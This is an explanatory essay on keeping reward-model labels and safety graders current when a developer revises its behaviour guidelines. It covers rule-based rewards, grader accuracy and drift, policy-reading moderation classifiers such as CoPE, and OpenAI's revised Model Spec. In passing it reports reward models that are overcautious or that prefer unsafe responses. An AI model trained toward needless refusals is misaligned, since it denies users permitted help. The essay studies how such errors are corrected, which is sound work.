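The work depends on which part of the policy the developer revises.

| Revision | Effect on human labels | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer refusals without an apology | None | Rank the synthetic responses again and refit the weights |
| Redefine "judgmental" | Recheck that proposition in the 518 responses | Rewrite the grader's prompt and refit |
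| Add a proposition about hotlines outside the user's region | Label it for the first time | Write a prompt, generate examples and refit |
| Treat a new kind of request as unsafe | Add examples of it to the 518 | Find such prompts, and perhaps retrain the model that detects them |
| Change what counts as helpful | Old comparisons may be outdated | Pool, relabel or discard them, as with any preference data |

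The developer also has to retrain the assistant after any of these revisions, because the assistant learns from the reward and not directly from the propositions.

Rules can also correct a reward model that has already learned from old labels. Mu and colleagues report that their method improved both overcautious reward models and ones that sometimes preferred unsafe responses. In the screw example, the pooled labels put the long answer ahead by 0.49, while the new guideline alone would put it behind by 1.39, so the rule would have to lower its relative score by 1.88. If the answers are 400 and 30 words long, that is a penalty of about 0.51 per 100 words.

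The clause applies only when both responses solve the problem, so the developer would also need a proposition for "solves the problem", with enough weight that a short wrong answer doesn't beat a long correct one. Where the text reveals the guideline version, the reward model may already have learned most of the new preference. In the earlier example, its gap on such pairs was −1.05, and the same penalty would change it to −2.93, so the developer would need some comparisons made under the new guideline to fit the size of the correction.

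### Graders make errors, and new graders make different ones

Replacing labelers with a grader introduces another source of inconsistency. On the 518 labeled responses, the largest grader classified 93.6% of propositions correctly, and smaller graders classified 74.8%, 68.1% and 43.8% correctly. Even the 93.6% may be too high, since the researchers tuned the prompts on the same responses. At that accuracy, if errors were independent, about half of all responses would have at least one error among ten propositions.

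A grader that keeps making the same errors is at least consistent over time, but developers often replace their models. Two graders that are each 93.6% accurate, with independent errors, would disagree 12% of the time. Real graders probably share many mistakes, so they would usually disagree less often. Graders can also differ in what content they tolerate. Mu and colleagues used a grader trained only for helpfulness because it was more precise at labeling disallowed content, so a successor with more safety training might grade the same text differently, however capable it is.

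The answer to this objection is that a team can run a grader again. Labelers who worked in March may have left or changed their minds by June, but the team can still use a saved grader to judge new responses by the March prompts, or a new grader to judge all the old responses. Stored verdicts therefore need a tag for the grader's version and its prompt, and so do the relabeled HH-RLHF comparisons.

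The 518 responses can also serve as anchors if the team regrades them with each new model. They are enough to reveal a large change, but a small one in a subgroup could go unnoticed. Only 118 were examples for gentler refusals, such as a sympathetic reply to someone asking about self-harm, so a four-point fall in accuracy there is about five answers.

These human labels can go out of date too. "Contains a short apology" will probably mean the same thing next year, but people may change their view of what is judgmental, and a grader that follows the new meaning would look inaccurate against the old labels. To update the labels, one person could recheck a proposition in all 518 responses in a little over four hours, at 30 seconds each. The original answers are still worth keeping, so that the team can tell a change in the grader from a change in the definition.

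### Classifiers that read the policy

Some content moderation models take a written policy as input each time they judge a text, so a developer can edit the policy without retraining the model. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) presents one with 9 billion parameters. Of the eleven other systems it lists, three accept a policy in this way and six have fixed categories. Moderation models classify content instead of comparing responses, but a reward model that takes a guideline as input might, like them, ignore it and apply whatever it learned in training.

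A model can easily learn to ignore the policy text if its training policies mostly agree. When every policy forbids threats, the model can label threats correctly without reading any policy. CoPE's training method, Contradictory Example Training, is meant to teach the model to interpret policies instead of memorizing them. It uses examples whose labels conflict across policies. If a post about buying cannabis violates one policy and complies with another, the model can't predict both labels from the post alone and has to use the policy text.

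Double labeling produces examples of this kind. Pairs whose majority choice flips between guideline versions would give an ordinary reward model contradictory labels, but they may be the most useful pairs in the dataset for a model that takes the guideline as input. A team that has paid for double labeling to measure the effect of a revision could reuse those labels for training, attaching to each the full text of the guideline version it was made under.

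The evidence on how well such models follow a changed policy is mixed. Chakrabarti and colleagues report that CoPE was at least as accurate as frontier models across seven kinds of harm, at about 1% of their size. But they also cite Ma and colleagues, who argue that moderation models often overfit to a few training policies and become unreliable on unseen or changing ones. And they cite Palla and colleagues, who found that small changes in a prompt's wording made the results inconsistent.

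As with reward models, overall accuracy can hide a failure to follow a narrow revision, so a developer should separately test the classifier on texts whose verdict the revision changes. The test should include both texts that are newly permitted and texts that are newly forbidden, because a classifier that has merely become stricter would pass a test made only of new prohibitions.

### Qualities that no rule names

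Rules cover only what their writers thought of. When Sparrow's labelers looked for any harmful statement instead of a violation of a particular rule, at least 19 of 566 dialogues contained harms outside the specific rules. General quality is even harder to divide into rules, since a eulogy can be accurate, polite, concise and on topic and still be one that no family would want to read aloud.

Both projects combine rules with ordinary comparisons, using rules for criteria they can state and human choices for the rest. This division is sensible, but it limits how much rules can help with outdated labels. A change in the refusal policy is easy to make, but a change in what makes a eulogy good affects the comparisons, where no rule distinguishes the old standard from the new one. Adding a rule for every such quality would create other difficulties. Glaese and colleagues asked labelers to judge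 at most five rules per dialogue to avoid tiring them, and expected that hundreds or thousands of rules would need a different model design.

### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a version organized around five values: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. A labeling guideline based on the old version would need revising to match, though the Spec isn't itself a labeling guideline.

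According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI adjusted some default behaviors and retired most of the detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and said it was exploring new training methods. This detailed summary mentions no plan for training data collected under earlier versions. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the new balance, so more revisions may follow.

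The size of an edit doesn't reliably predict how many labels it would flip. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz compares the two versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice, despite many line edits. One change lets users override the principle on controlling side effects, which was previously among the rules that only OpenAI could set. Mowshowitz relays an assessment by the AI model Opus that this makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. If so, the change would flip hardly any labels, even though it sounds important.

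The removal of the sections "love humanity" and "be curious" could affect more labels. Suppose labelers had followed a guideline based on the old Spec and preferred an answer because it showed more curiosity about the user's hobby. The new Spec drops that criterion, but the label may still reflect what many people like. Under the new Spec, the better style depends on the user, so a comparison that doesn't record what the user wanted can't show which style is better. Adding the Spec's text to the reward model's input wouldn't supply the missing information.

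Another edit, which should change no judgments, renames the model in the Spec from "the assistant" to "GPT". A team with a grader or classifier that reads the Spec could run it twice on the same responses, changing only the name. Any differences in the verdicts would come from randomness or sensitivity to wording, and their number would give a baseline for judging the effect of the substantive edits.
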